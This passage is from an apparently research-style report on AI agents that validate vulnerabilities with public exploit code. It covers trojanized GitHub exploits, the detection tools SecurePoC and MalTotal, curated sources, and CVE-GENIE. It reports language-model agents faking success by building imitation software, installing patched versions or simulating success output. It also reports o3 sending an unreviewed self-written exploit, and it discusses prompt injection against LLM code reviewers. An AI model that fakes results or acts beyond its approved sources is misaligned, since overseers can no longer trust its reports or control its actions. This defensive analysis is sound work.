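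The malicious share can fall as genuine exploits appear. For CVE-2024-3400, a critical flaw in Palo Alto firewalls from 2024, the platform describes one trojan alongside more than 40 legitimate exploits, a proportion close to the Leiden average. An agent that waited a few days would probably have better odds of picking a genuine exploit, but a company with an exposed firewall may not want to wait.

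### How SecurePoC works

SecurePoC searches for parts of a repository that might attack the tester, and leaves the decision to an analyst. It never runs the code, so it can handle exploits for any kind of target.

SecurePoC first looks for compiled programs, which it recognizes by their contents, so renaming a file doesn't hide it. It also uses regular expressions (text search patterns) to find public IP addresses, web addresses and encoded data. El Yadmani and colleagues consider an address written into the code suspicious because an exploit's author can't know in advance which system a tester will attack. The tool tries to leave out addresses in comments and help menus.

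Encoded data is harder to judge because exploits often use it to carry the input that triggers a flaw, while attackers also use it to hide commands. Two common encodings, base64 and hexadecimal, write any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. SecurePoC decodes what it can and shows whether the result is readable text or a known file type. It skips base64 strings shorter than 16 characters because too many ordinary words would match.

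SecurePoC then calculates a hash of each program, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks up the hash on VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no record of the program, SecurePoC uploads it for scanning. It also looks up the domain names and IP addresses it found. The analyst gets a list of findings with the results of these lookups. A typical flagged repository had 414 lines of code and two findings, so the list saves a lot of reading.

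### What SecurePoC catches and misses

The team ran SecurePoC on its whole collection in about six hours. The tool flagged 5,874 of the 19,761 repositories it finished scanning, or almost 30%. It did not finish another 662, which were too large or took more than ten minutes. An agent should treat such a repository as unreviewed, because an attacker could add enough junk data to make the scan fail.

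An experienced analyst checked a random sample of 367 flagged repositories by hand. Some findings were mistakes. Of the 160 supposed IP addresses, 42 were version numbers, and nearly half of the hexadecimal strings were irrelevant. The compiled programs and web addresses were all real, but most were probably harmless. VirusTotal flagged 281 of them, and the analyst confirmed only 43 as malicious.

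The 2.5% estimate comes from this sample, in which 33 of the 312 repositories with programs or web addresses had at least one that the analyst confirmed as malicious. El Yadmani and colleagues applied that rate to all 4,839 such repositories in the collection and got 508, which is about 2.5% of the total. Because the estimate depends on only 33 cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.7% to 3.3%. The team calls the estimate a lower bound because it leaves out IP addresses, encoded data, and anything that VirusTotal did not flag.

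The analyst read 100 repositories that SecurePoC had not flagged, to look for misses. Three contained encoded data that the tool should have found, but none was malicious. This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out many misses. If 3% of the almost 14,000 unflagged repositories were malicious, SecurePoC would have missed around 400, and a sample of 100 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty.

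Datadog Security Labs tested SecurePoC on 49 known malicious repositories, all from one campaign. The attackers had hidden commands in a configuration file of more than 45,000 lines, in a compiled file, or in a long base64 string. SecurePoC flagged something useful for all three methods. In the configuration file, it flagged only harmless strings, but Datadog's researchers thought the file's length would make any analyst suspicious. An agent may need an explicit instruction to treat that length as suspicious.

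SecurePoC's list of program types covers Windows, Linux and Mac programs but not ZIP archives, so SecurePoC might have missed the Webrat malware, which was in a password-protected ZIP file.

False alarms are less of a problem for an agent than for a busy analyst, because an agent can often try another exploit for the same CVE. If only one public exploit exists, somebody has to look at the findings.

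### Language models as reviewers

Unlike a search pattern, a language model can judge what code is for. Exploit Intelligence Platform has a model read every exploit in its database and sort it into categories such as working exploit, trojan, suspicious or stub. After classifying more than 70,000 exploits, it reported dozens of confirmed trojans and hundreds of suspicious repositories. Its post from five days earlier, *Building Exploit Intel from Scratch*, mentions hundreds of trojans, which probably includes the suspicious ones.

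These numbers are surprisingly low, since at the Leiden rate 70,000 exploits would include about 1,750 malicious ones. This could be partly because the platform also collects exploits from Metasploit and ExploitDB, which should be safer than GitHub. Its model may also miss some trojans. The platform has published no error rate, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes.

One of its examples would have been difficult for SecurePoC. The repository claimed to exploit a minor Linux flaw, but its C++ code stole passwords. When the user ran *sudo*, which asks for a password before running a command as administrator, the malware stopped it and displayed a fake password prompt. It hid in a folder whose name looked like that of the Chromium browser but contained an unusual accented letter. The malware came as source code, and the published excerpt sends the passwords to the local machine's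 own address, so SecurePoC might have found nothing to flag. That address may be a placeholder, in which case this copy would not have sent the passwords to anyone.

The Palo Alto trojan shows how hard classification can be. The script installed hidden code that would run whenever Python started, then deleted itself. Exploit Intelligence Platform presents it as an attack on people testing their firewalls. But the hidden code monitors a Palo Alto firewall's log files and writes to its web pages, so it would do little on an ordinary test machine. It looks more like a backdoor for the firewall. Even if the platform's description of the intended victim may be wrong, rejecting the script was right, because an agent that ran it on the target could have left a backdoor in a customer's firewall.

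Researchers have tested language models more carefully on malicious packages than on exploits. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. The models missed few malicious packages, but in about half of the configurations, more than half of the packages a model flagged were harmless. GPT-4.1 made almost no mistakes, but the test used files from only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages.

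In a larger test, the models had to identify what made 370 malicious packages suspicious. On average, they missed 79% of the suspicious dependencies and 60% of the suspicious authors. They also missed 77% of the conditions that determine when malware runs, such as ChocoPoC's check for the name of the exploit script. Ryan and colleagues point out that some of the necessary facts, such as an author's history or a package's popularity, are not in the code. Even a more capable model wouldn't find them there, but a program could look them up and supply them. The team recommends using language models to pick out suspicious packages for a person to review.

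Giving a model less code can improve its answers. In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model whole repositories and found that a quarter were too long for it to read. The model missed 4.1% of the malicious samples it could read in full, but only 0.5% when the researchers gave it just the relevant lines. Their system therefore finds calls to sensitive functions, such as those that run commands or send data, traces which other code leads to them, and shows the model only these parts.

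MalTotal averaged an F1 score of 93.1% across five programming languages. F1 combines the share of malicious samples a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. MalTotal also scanned about 120,000 GitHub repositories with suspicious popularity patterns and found 564 previously unknown malicious ones. The scan cost $338, or less than a cent per repository, so price is not a good reason for an agent to skip review.

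MalTotal's results for Python imply that it caught about 97% of malicious packages and wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless ones. If it did equally well on 1,000 exploit repositories, 25 of them malicious, it would catch about 24 of the malicious ones and wrongly reject around 40 harmless ones. An agent that ran five of the approved repositories would have about a half-percent chance of running a malicious one, compared with 12% without a review.

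MalTotal would probably do worse on exploits, because the benchmark's harmless samples were ordinary software. Zhao and colleagues found that its false alarms often involved system administration or testing tools, which build and run commands much as malware does, and exploits do so even more. For three of the five languages, the malicious samples also came from a collection of malware source code on GitHub. None of the 899 repositories in the revised Leiden study matched that collection. Twelve repositories in the full Leiden dataset did, but El Yadmani and colleagues did not count them as malicious, because publishing malware openly is different from disguising it as an exploit.

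The security company Empirical Security instead checks whether a repository contains an exploit at all. It trained a classifier on experts' judgments and on a language model's descriptions of the code. The company's *Trojan RAT* reports scores for 15 fake exploits from the Webrat campaign. None scored above 64%, and the company lists a repository as an exploit only if it scores at least 87%. However, 15 repositories from one campaign are a small test. Like PentestAgent's questions, the classifier would probably let through a working exploit that also contains a trojan.

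### Human review at VulnCheck

In *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, Peterson (2026) reports that VulnCheck's analysts reviewed about 20,000 exploits in 2025 and more than 17,800 in 2026 by mid-August. Malicious code makes up only a small part of what they see, but Peterson gives no percentage. The analysts put code they can't read in a separate category. Peterson thinks most of it is malicious, so a count of confirmed malware would be too low.

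VulnCheck sells exploit data, so it benefits when customers distrust free code on GitHub. Exploit Intelligence Platform describes itself as non-commercial and has no paid tier, though its warnings about trojans also advertise its service. Neither has published a test of how often its reviewers are wrong.

In one case, an attacker copied VulnCheck's scanner for a Juniper flaw and added a short function that assembled a command from a list of single letters, then ran it to download malware. The complete web address never appeared in the file, so a search for web addresses would not have found it. A person or a language model reading the function would have had good reason to suspect it, and a comparison with the original scanner would have revealed the addition immediately.

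Another repository offered an exploit for cPanel, a program for managing web servers. Its author had encoded the malicious code in base64 twice, and decoding it produced another script containing more double-encoded data. An automatic reviewer has to keep decoding until nothing encoded is left, or reject the file. VulnCheck's analysts reject unreadable code even if they can't prove it is malicious, which is a sensible rule for an agent too.

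People can also report malicious repositories to GitHub, which Peterson says has removed almost every one that VulnCheck reported, usually within a week. The Leiden team reported its findings in October 2022, but 851 of the 899 malicious repositories it identified were still online the following May, according to El Yadmani and colleagues. GitHub may respond faster to a few well-documented reports than to hundreds at once. Since removal can take months, an agent can't assume that malicious repositories will be gone by the time it searches.

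### When the visible code is clean

The usual advice is to read the code before running it. Peterson repeats this several times, and Exploit Intelligence Platform tells testers to read every line. Reading the code would have exposed most of the examples these sources describe, but not ChocoPoC, whose malware was in a transitive dependency.

SecurePoC would probably have found nothing in a ChocoPoC repository, since it examines only what is in the repository. MalTotal has the same limitation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it can't detect a harmless-looking package that depends on a malicious one. They also describe malware that it missed because the source code only started a separate PowerShell script containing the harmful commands.

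Reading the code is necessary, but reading the packages' source files as well would not have been enough here, because the malicious part was compiled. Information about the packages, rather than their code, first alerted YesWeHack's analysts.

El Yadmani's own advice in 2022 was more cautious. According to HKCERT, he recommended reading the code carefully and, if it was too obfuscated to analyze, running it in an isolated virtual machine while watching for suspicious traffic. An agent could follow the same order, but it should also use the isolated machine even when the code looks clean, if it uses unfamiliar packages.

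### What a review has to cover

A review has to cover every file in the repository, including configuration and project files, not just the exploit script and the README. The reviewer should know which files it has not read in full, and an agent should not run anything in the repository until the reviewer has read them all.

Compiled programs also count as unread, even if VirusTotal detects no malware in them, unless the agent can build them from source code it has reviewed. Locked archives and code that stays unreadable after decoding count as unread as well.

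The review also has to cover all the packages and their ages, as YesWeHack's did, and record the exact version of each.

The account behind the repository is weaker evidence. An account only a few days old is a reason for caution, but many honest researchers have little history on GitHub. Most of the malicious repositories in the 2022 study belonged to people with only one repository in the collection. Stars are even less useful. El Yadmani and colleagues found that at least three quarters of both the malicious and the other repositories had none, while Exploit Intelligence Platform found 280 stars on a self-described "HoneyPoC" whose code deletes every file on the machine.

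Code similarity is more promising. The Leiden team compared repositories for the same CVE and found that malicious ones resembled each other slightly more than harmless ones did. The difference is too small to show whether a given repository is malicious, but a reviewer could compare each new exploit with known trojans.

### Keeping the reviewer apart from the runner

*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) points out that a language model that reviews hostile code is itself exposed to prompt injection. *The End of Code Review* (2026) gives the same warning, even though it argues that coding agents can replace human reviewers.

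The reviewing model should therefore not be able to run code. In AI Now's experiment, the agents that reviewed the library could also run programs, and the hostile program ran during the review. A safer reviewer would receive the files as text and return a verdict in a fixed format. It would have no command line, package installer or passwords. A separate program would look up the packages and accounts, so the reviewer would not need to open links from the repository.

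This would not stop an attacker from persuading the model to approve a malicious exploit. *The End of Code Review* suggests requiring several agents, preferably based on different models, to review the code and agree. It also recommends that reviewers say when they are unsure, because a language model may approve code where a doubtful person would ask a question. But one misleading comment could still fool several models, so some rules should be outside the models' control. For instance, ordinary software can block a repository that contains a program without source code or a package published last week, even if every model approves it.

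The runner also has to use exactly the files that the reviewer saw, because repositories change. El Yadmani and colleagues report that 4,923 of the 92,602 repositories the Leiden team had collected had changed by March 2025. If the reviewer approves a link and the runner downloads the code again, an attacker can replace the code between the review and the second download. The agent should download everything once, record a hash of each file and package, and refuse to run anything that doesn't match.

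If a validation agent edits an exploit or installs another package after a failed attempt, the reviewer has to check the changed code before the agent tries again. If the agent only corrected the target address, ordinary software can confirm that nothing else changed, but a new package needs the full review.

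## MUT-1244 and restricting where exploit code comes from

An agent has less code to review if it downloads exploits only from sources that check what they publish. Datadog Security Labs' *Getting a taste of your own medicine* (2024) describes a campaign by MUT-1244 that infected people who downloaded exploits from unvetted GitHub repositories. MUT stands for "mysterious unattributed threat", Datadog's label for attackers it can't link to a known group.

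### The 49 repositories

The attackers published 49 trojanized repositories, apparently the same ones Datadog used to test SecurePoC. About half had a CVE number in their names, and the rest included general tools, such as a PDF watermark remover. Dozens of fake accounts starred and forked one another's repositories. Most of these accounts were weeks old and had AI-generated profile pictures.

Many of the CVEs were old. Six repositories under six accounts claimed to exploit the same 2019 vulnerability, and several others claimed to exploit one from 2001. Waiting a few days after a disclosure, which can improve an agent's odds with a new CVE, would not have helped here.

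The repositories delivered the same malware in four ways. Some contained a real exploit that probably worked, with a backdoor in the middle of a very long *configure* file, a script that developers normally run before compiling a program. Others hid the malware in a file such as a PDF and used a fake exploit to extract and run it. In a third group, the attackers copied a real Python exploit and added a function that appeared to prepare the attack. The function decoded a hidden script, saved it and ran it, but only on Linux and similar systems, which include the Kali machines that many agents use. The remaining repositories required a malicious package from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages.

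The malware installed a backdoor and stole private SSH keys, which people use to log in to other machines. It also stole environment variables and the contents of certain folders, including the one that usually holds keys for Amazon's cloud. An agent's test machine may well hold all of this data. The attackers had left access tokens for their own online storage in the code, so anyone who analyzed the malware could have downloaded the victims' files.

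Datadog puts the number of victims at hundreds in its summary and at dozens in its detailed findings. Most were security researchers, red teamers and other people who download PoCs. Datadog confirmed that some had cloned and run the malicious repositories, which is stronger evidence than ChocoPoC's download counts. Some victims may have come from a separate phishing campaign, for which the attackers had the email addresses of 2,758 academics.

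The attackers also obtained more than 390,000 logins, apparently for WordPress sites. Datadog believes other criminals had already stolen these logins and exposed them to the attackers by checking them with one of the trojanized tools. Datadog did not test whether the logins worked.

### Exploit listings as an unchecked route

Feedly and Vulnmon, which listed several of these repositories, match exploits by name, as is common. According to Empirical Security, threat-intelligence teams usually search GitHub for mentions of a CVE and treat the repositories they find as exploits for it, sometimes with a manual review. An attacker can therefore get a repository listed by naming it after a CVE.

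Other tools also use these listings. Debian's manual describes a program that looks up CVEs and takes its GitHub exploits from an index of PoC repositories. If an agent finds the same exploit through this program and on a threat-intelligence site, two sources may seem to have confirmed it, when both have only matched the name.

Datadog points out that Feedly and Vulnmon do not vouch for the code they list. An agent should treat a listing as a search result and judge the linked repository. A list of approved sources should name the publishers of the code, not the sites that link to it.

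### What each source checks

An operator could limit an agent to Metasploit modules, verified ExploitDB entries, Nuclei templates, or a commercial library such as the one for the penetration-testing product Core Impact. All of these sources test whether an exploit works, but their published rules contain much less about whether it could harm the machine that runs it.

| Source | Who checks before publication | Does it work? | Is it safe for the test machine? |
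|---|---|---|---|
| Metasploit | Normally someone other than the author | Yes | No stated test, but reviewers see the source code |
| ExploitDB, verified entries | The ExploitDB team | Yes | Accounts differ |
| Nuclei templates | Two reviewers at the company behind Nuclei | Yes | No stated test, but most templates only describe requests |
| Core Impact library | The vendor's team, which also writes the exploits | Yes | Yes, according to the vendor |
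| GitHub at large | Nobody | No | No |

Metasploit accepts modules from anyone, but contributors have to supply test results, instructions for setting up the vulnerable software, and steps a reviewer can repeat. It refuses untested code copied from the internet or from a language model, and mentions AI-written submissions that looked neat but did nothing they claimed to do. Metasploit's *Acceptance Guidelines* are also mostly about reliability, but one rule may help expose malware. Modules have to use Metasploit's own functions for network connections, so a module that opened its own connection to an unrelated server would stand out.

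The Exploit Database (ExploitDB) receives dozens of submissions a day and tests them in a lab "when possible". OffSec, the training company that runs the archive, says in its *Exploit Database 2022 Update* (2022) that the verified mark means its team has confirmed that an exploit works. University of the Pacific's *Exploit Proof-of-Concept (PoC) Cheat Sheet* warns that nobody has tested the entries without the mark.

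Other accounts say the team checks for safety too. El Yadmani and colleagues write that ExploitDB validates the legitimacy of exploits as well as their effectiveness. *Locating Public Exploits*, on Enrico Marogna's wiki, says that trusted members review and run verified exploits, which adds assurance that they are safe. It also describes a fake SSH exploit that deletes the user's files. A lab test would expose that immediately, but a MUT-1244 repository with a working exploit could pass, so an agent shouldn't take the verified mark as proof of safety.

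OffSec includes the mark in its publicly downloadable data, so an agent can at least filter out unverified entries before it opens any code.

ProjectDiscovery's *Open by design, trusted by enterprises* describes how the company behind Nuclei reviews templates. Its team recreates the vulnerable system in a lab and checks that the template reports only real vulnerabilities. A second reviewer then repeats the test. Templates may send only read-only, non-destructive requests. This rule protects the target, and it required the team to remove destructive parts from the first community template for Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used Java library.

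Nuclei's template format is the test machine's main protection. Most templates describe requests that Nuclei sends itself, so there is no third-party program to run. But Nuclei also supports templates that contain code. It uses signatures to detect altered templates, but in 2024 the security company Wiz found a way around the check.

ThaiCERT's *Nuclei Vulnerability Discovered, Posing Risk of Signature Bypass and Malicious Code Execution* (2025) explains that Nuclei's signature check and template parser handled line breaks differently, so an attacker could add malicious code to a template while its signature stayed valid. NVD's *CVE-2024-43405 Detail* lists versions from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.3.2 as vulnerable. An agent can avoid most of this risk by refusing templates that contain code.

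Core Security's *Core Certified Exploits* advertises a library of exploits that the company's own team writes and validates. Customers have to trust Core Security's description of its testing, but a stranger can't simply submit an exploit. When an agent downloads an exploit from GitHub, where anyone can post one, the agent's own review is the only check.

### PentestMCP and a fixed set of tools

PentestAgent searches the open web for exploits. *PentestMCP*, a toolkit from Portland State University, instead gives a language model ten tools for scanning with Nmap and Nuclei, sending web requests, and finding and running Metasploit modules. None of these tools clones a repository or runs a downloaded script on the test machine.

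In one test, the target had the Apache Struts flaw that attackers used in the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit-reporting company. The agent found a Metasploit module for the flaw, read its description, chose a payload, and looked up the settings the payload needed. The attack gave the agent a command line with root access, which it used to read the target's password file.

PentestMCP also compared four models on this flaw and on EternalBlue, a Windows flaw from the same year. Two of the four models exploited each flaw. GPT-4o failed on Struts because it chose a payload for the wrong kind of processor. Grok 4 identified EternalBlue but didn't find a suitable module, although Metasploit has one. All four models are now old and the test covered only two famous flaws, but the failures show that an agent can fail to exploit a vulnerability even when its approved source has an exploit for it.

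In the Struts test, OpenAI's o3 wrote its own exploit and sent it with the web-request tool instead of using Metasploit. This kept strangers' code off the test machine, but the target received an exploit nobody had reviewed. An operator who wants only reviewed exploits to reach the target therefore has to restrict the web-request tool as well.

The tools also let the agent run commands on a target it has broken into. Those commands could download an unreviewed program onto the target, so the limit on sources has to apply there too.

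### How many vulnerabilities the curated sources cover

Exploit Intel's *Latest Vulnerabilities with Public Exploits* tracks 352,078 CVEs and lists exploits for 54,218 of them, about 15%. It counts only 4,139 Nuclei templates. Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, puts the number of Metasploit exploits at about 4,000 in its *Vulnerability & Exploit Database*.

ExploitDB is much larger. In *A Follow-up to the Exploit-DB and 0day.today Comparison*, Baines counted about 45,000 exploits there, covering nearly 25,000 CVEs. That count includes unverified entries, so an agent restricted to verified ones would have fewer exploits available.

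The difference is greater for new vulnerabilities. VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of the CVEs numbered in 2025, while Rapid7's *Metasploit 2025 Annual Wrap-Up* reports 139 new modules. Even if each module had covered a different one of those CVEs, Metasploit would have added exploits for only about 1.3% of them.

The 1.3% figure exaggerates the loss, because many of the other exploits are useless. *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, 2026) reports that much of the AI-generated code behind the recent growth does not work or is fake. By the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of that year's CVEs. Metasploit's guidelines limit web exploits to popular applications, so it probably covers more of the vulnerabilities that matter than the 1.3% suggests.

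Even an agent that searches all of GitHub won't find exploits for some vulnerabilities that attackers use. About a third of the 2025 CVEs that ransomware groups are known to have used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, according to Condon.

An agent that can get exploit code only from certain sources needs a way to report that it could not test a vulnerability. Otherwise, it could report a system as "not vulnerable" just because it found no exploit.

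### The cost of waiting

YesWeHack writes that "every hour counts" when a critical flaw affects many systems, and that most scanner vendors, itself included, build their checks from community exploits for this reason. A curated source can be almost as fast. ProjectDiscovery says it released a template for a flaw in a popular VPN product within 24 hours, and its safer Log4Shell template on the same day as the community's first version. The company chose these examples to advertise its speed, so the usual wait may be longer. According to its documentation, Nuclei downloads templates from the latest release, so most users get a new template only with the next release.

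Metasploit has a faster process for urgent flaws, in which its team may take over an unfinished module. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap-Up 12/19/2025* (2025) describes improvements to a React2Shell module that already existed. The malicious ChocoPoC repository for the same flaw appeared on December 8, so an agent that waited for Metasploit would have had a reviewed exploit at most 11 days later. ExploitDB may take longer because it can be slow to update, according to Metasploit's contributor guide.

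Whether such a delay matters depends on the vulnerability. Of the exploited vulnerabilities covered in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 23.43% were known to be exploited on or before the day the CVE was published, so any wait would have been harmful. But the median time from publication to inclusion in VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities was 80 days, so waiting a week or two would often have done little harm.

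Mandiant's mean of minus seven days doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Mandiant counts from the release of the patch and a few very early attacks can pull down a mean. A company that can't wait for a reviewed exploit can also patch based on the version number alone.

### Rules for code from other sources

Some operators will still want exploits from GitHub when no curated source has one. They can reduce the risk by having the agent run only the exact commit, or saved state of the repository, that passed review. Git gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents, so the repository's owner can't later change the code under the same identifier. Metasploit guards against a similar problem by telling its committers, who can add code to the project, to avoid GitHub's merge button, because unreviewed code could get in just before the merge.

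Pinning the exploit to a specific commit does not help if the code was already malicious and the reviewer missed it, or if the exploit downloads its malware later, as the fake LDAPNightmare exploit did. It also doesn't pin the packages the exploit depends on. One MUT-1244 project accepted any compatible later version of its malicious npm package, so the attackers could have changed what users installed without touching the repository.

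The agent can instead install dependencies from a reviewed mirror, a private copy of a package registry that contains only the packages and versions a reviewer has approved, including transitive dependencies. A mirror would have blocked the MUT-1244 and ChocoPoC packages and the hijacked release of Microsoft's Agent Framework unless a reviewer had approved them. But it would have missed the other three MUT-1244 methods, which put the malware in the repository's own files.

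A rule against compiled programs without source code would not have caught the MUT-1244 malware in the PDF unless the rule covered every file the reviewer can't read. Even that broader rule would have let through the backdoor in the *configure* file and the added Python function, because both were text. The rule also matters for reputable publishers, because OffSec offers a separate collection of precompiled exploits, according to *Locating Public Exploits*.

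Holding code from new accounts for human review would have caught much of the MUT-1244 campaign in late 2024. It would not catch an attacker who opened accounts a year in advance or stole one with a long history. A new package from an old account could also get through, so the agent has to check the age of both the package and the account.

### Poisoned contributions to a curated source

These rules offer little protection if a curated source accepts malicious code and the agent trusts everything from that source. Of the 66 people who contributed to Metasploit in 2025, 41 were new to the project, so its safety depends on reviewing their code. A trojanized exploit has already got into MDUT Extend, and YesWeHack warns that attackers could reach Nuclei in a similar way.

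Converting an exploit to a curated source's format removes some of the danger. Metasploit encourages beginners to turn ExploitDB entries into modules, which means adapting them to use Metasploit's functions. An honest contributor who rewrites the attack is unlikely to carry over malware from the original, but a dishonest one can add new malware to the module.

Reviewers are also at risk because they run submissions to test them. A trojan in a submission could steal the key a reviewer uses to sign code. Metasploit has its committers sign each merge to prove that it comes from them, but a thief with the key could produce the same signature.

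An operator can also pin the version of the curated collection and delay routine updates by a few days, so that other users have time to notice a malicious module. If an urgent vulnerability needs a new module sooner, a person can read that module and add it separately. Security fixes for the tool itself should not wait, since an old version of Nuclei would still have the flaw in its signature check.

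## CVE-GENIE and exploits that do not work

An exploit that contains no malware can still do harm if it doesn't work, because the agent may report a vulnerable server as safe and the owner may leave it unpatched. CVE-GENIE, a research system from 2025, rebuilds the vulnerable software and tests each exploit against it. A validation agent could do the same before relying on an exploit to judge whether a server is vulnerable.

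### The first React2Shell exploits

React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182) lets an attacker without a password run code on servers that use certain features of React, a toolkit for building websites, or of frameworks based on it, such as Next.js. The fix came out on December 3, 2025. Early the next day, Davidson (2025), who discovered the flaw, warned in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* that many of the exploits in circulation were not genuine.

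The invalid exploits worked only if a site's developer had deliberately let visitors call dangerous functions, such as one that runs system commands. The real flaw doesn't require this, and Next.js doesn't expose these functions. An agent that ran one of these exploits against an ordinary Next.js server would have seen it fail even if the server was vulnerable. Davidson worried about such false negatives because publications and some vulnerability aggregators had already referred to the invalid exploits.

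Baines (2025) reports in *React2Shell Exploits on GitHub* that the first wave of exploits was almost entirely useless AI-generated code, and that a working exploit appeared only on the afternoon of December 4. Trying more exploits before then would not have helped much. Ten failures would have looked like good evidence that a server was safe, but would have shown only that ten repositories had the same kind of mistake.

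By noon on December 10, VulnCheck had approved 128 React2Shell exploits on GitHub and blocked 127. Trend Micro's *CVE-2025-55182* reports that most of about 145 exploits did not trigger the flaw. The results may differ because the two companies looked at different repositories or applied different standards. VulnCheck, for instance, also accepts code that demonstrates the flaw without taking control of the server.

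An agent limited to Metasploit would have avoided most of this. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) mentions a Metasploit module in its December 5 update, two days after disclosure.

A working test could also produce a wrong result. Some hosting providers had protected their customers' running servers against the attack, so a scanner could flag an unpatched server that an attacker couldn't exploit. Davidson suspected that many reports to bug bounty programs were false positives of this kind.

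One exploit Baines describes uses the flaw to install a small firewall on the target, which blocks further React2Shell attacks. If an agent ran this exploit before another, the second would fail even though the server's software was still unpatched. The agent would also have changed a customer's server without permission.

### Why broken exploits look convincing

In July 2025, h0wdy of GreyNoise found two broken exploits for Cisco products within two days. The first was presented as an exploit for CVE-2025-20281, but it attacked a different address on the device and sent different data than those in the original research. h0wdy briefly wondered whether it was for another CVE and checked with researchers at VulnCheck. Without their help, checking could have taken a whole day.

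The second exploit, for CVE-2025-20188, appeared in network traffic that GreyNoise had captured, so somebody was already sending it to machines. It contained the correct built-in access token for the Cisco software, but it uploaded its file to the wrong address. The file was also written as a script for one command language but contained commands from another. Horizon3, which had published a working exploit, confirmed that the file would never be saved on the device.

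The wrong address appeared in Horizon3's article, in a sample of Cisco's source code, so a language model that compared the exploit with the article could have found a match and approved it. To catch such errors, h0wdy and hrbrmstr recommend quickly testing exploits against vulnerable software in containers. They also warn that an unusual feature shared by several exploits may have been copied from one bad source.

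The problem seems to be growing. VulnCheck's analysts accepted about 51% of GitHub exploits over the previous couple of years but about 45% in 2026 up to mid-August, according to Peterson. The largest group of rejects, labeled "not an exploit", includes empty placeholders, written summaries and scripts that only check for a flaw. The second-largest is fake AI-generated code. The analysts also reject forks, some of which may be copies of working exploits, so the share of exploits that don't work is probably somewhat below the 55% rejected in 2026.

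Peterson analyzes one fake exploit for CVE-2026-55200, a memory flaw in libssh2, a library for secure connections. The script acts as if it has taken control of the target and waits for it to connect back. But an attacker can reach the vulnerable code only by using a particular form of encryption, and the script encrypts nothing. An agent that ran it would receive no connection and might decide that the target was safe.

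### How CVE-GENIE reproduces a vulnerability

Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, built CVE-GENIE to create collections of reproduced vulnerabilities for research. It produces what a validation agent needs before testing a live system: a vulnerable copy of the software, an exploit, and a way to tell whether the exploit worked. CVE-GENIE doesn't test live systems itself.

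One example is CVE-2024-4340, a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that analyzes database queries. If a query contains thousands of nested brackets, sqlparse calls itself over and over until Python stops it with an error, which can crash the program using the library.

CVE-GENIE first downloads the source code of the last affected version, here 0.4.4, along with the CVE's official description, security advisories and the code change that fixed the flaw. A language model condenses this material into a summary for the other agents.

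Next, CVE-GENIE rebuilds the software. One agent, which can only read files, works out what the finished installation should look like. This step has its own agent because many projects' README files are wrong or incomplete, and the agents tended to miss this when they had to explore and install at once. A second agent then installs the software, which for sqlparse takes a single command. Another language model, the critic, reads the log and decides whether the result is genuine.

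Another agent then develops the exploit. If an advisory includes one, the agent runs and adapts it. Otherwise, the agent writes its own from the source code and the description. A second critic checks that the exploit attacks the real software and could plausibly work outside the laboratory.

Finally, CVE-GENIE writes a verifier, a script that runs the exploit and prints a fixed string called a flag if the attack succeeded. The first verifier for sqlparse accepted any output that contained the name of the error, so a fake exploit could have passed by printing that name. After a third critic objected, CVE-GENIE rewrote the verifier to check that the installed sqlparse was older than 0.5.0 and that the error had come from sqlparse's own code.

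The flag comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which players must break into a system to read a secret hidden there. In CVE-GENIE, however, the verifier already contains the flag and prints it when its own checks pass, so the flag is only as reliable as those checks. An exploit that read a real secret from the vulnerable copy would be stronger evidence.

### What the critics prevent

The critics are necessary because language models sometimes fake success. Some models that could not install a project built a simplified imitation and used that instead. Others installed the newest version of a package, which already had the fix, or continued without checking that a server was running. Some wrote exploits that attacked a dummy program.

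Feedback from the critic helped the agents fix small problems, but an agent that had built an imitation usually still had one after five rounds. In these cases, the critic is mainly useful for rejecting the result.

Ullah and colleagues tested this on 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce reliably. Without critics, the system reproduced only eight, and false reproductions rose by 47%, which matches the proportion it failed to reproduce (seven of 15). A single agent that used o3 for everything reproduced none. These results strongly support dividing the work, but the 15 CVEs were among the easier ones, and current models may need less help.

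CVE-GENIE reproduced 428 of 841 CVEs (51%) published between June 2024 and May 2025, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. It had up to three attempts at each. For comparison, the team cites an earlier study in which experts spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory vulnerabilities, or about ten hours each. CVE-GENIE's success rate was highest for libraries (73%) and lower for web applications (45%) and desktop programs (18%), partly because it could use only a command line.

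All 841 CVEs were published flaws in known versions of software, so a failed attempt was no evidence that the software was safe. *FORGE* (2026), which presents a newer system for writing exploits, attributes 360 of CVE-GENIE's 413 failures to practical problems. CVE-GENIE could not set up the software in 110 cases, ran out of time or money in 198, and had other technical errors in 52.

### Running an exploit without triggering the flaw

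Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs with a similar system based on GPT-4o. The 102 included CVEs with and without public exploits. For some of the successes, a person had to fix the code or confirm that the attack had worked. The system required each exploit to print a clear success message, but the model could still simulate success, and a person then had to review the code or restart the run.

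Several of the failures the team describes were not caused by the exploit. The exploit for a flaw in *sudo* was correct, but the copy it was tested on was not vulnerable because Debian had backported the fix to an old version. An agent testing on such a copy could discard a good exploit. The team solved this by compiling the original developers' version.

Official descriptions can also be wrong or incomplete. The CVE entry for a flaw in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, suggests that a 346-frame video is enough to trigger it, but this failed in the team's tests, and the public exploit used 519 frames. The CVE summary for another flaw doesn't mention that it exists only in copies of the *curl* library built with an Apple component. An agent that tested a Linux copy would have seen every exploit fail.

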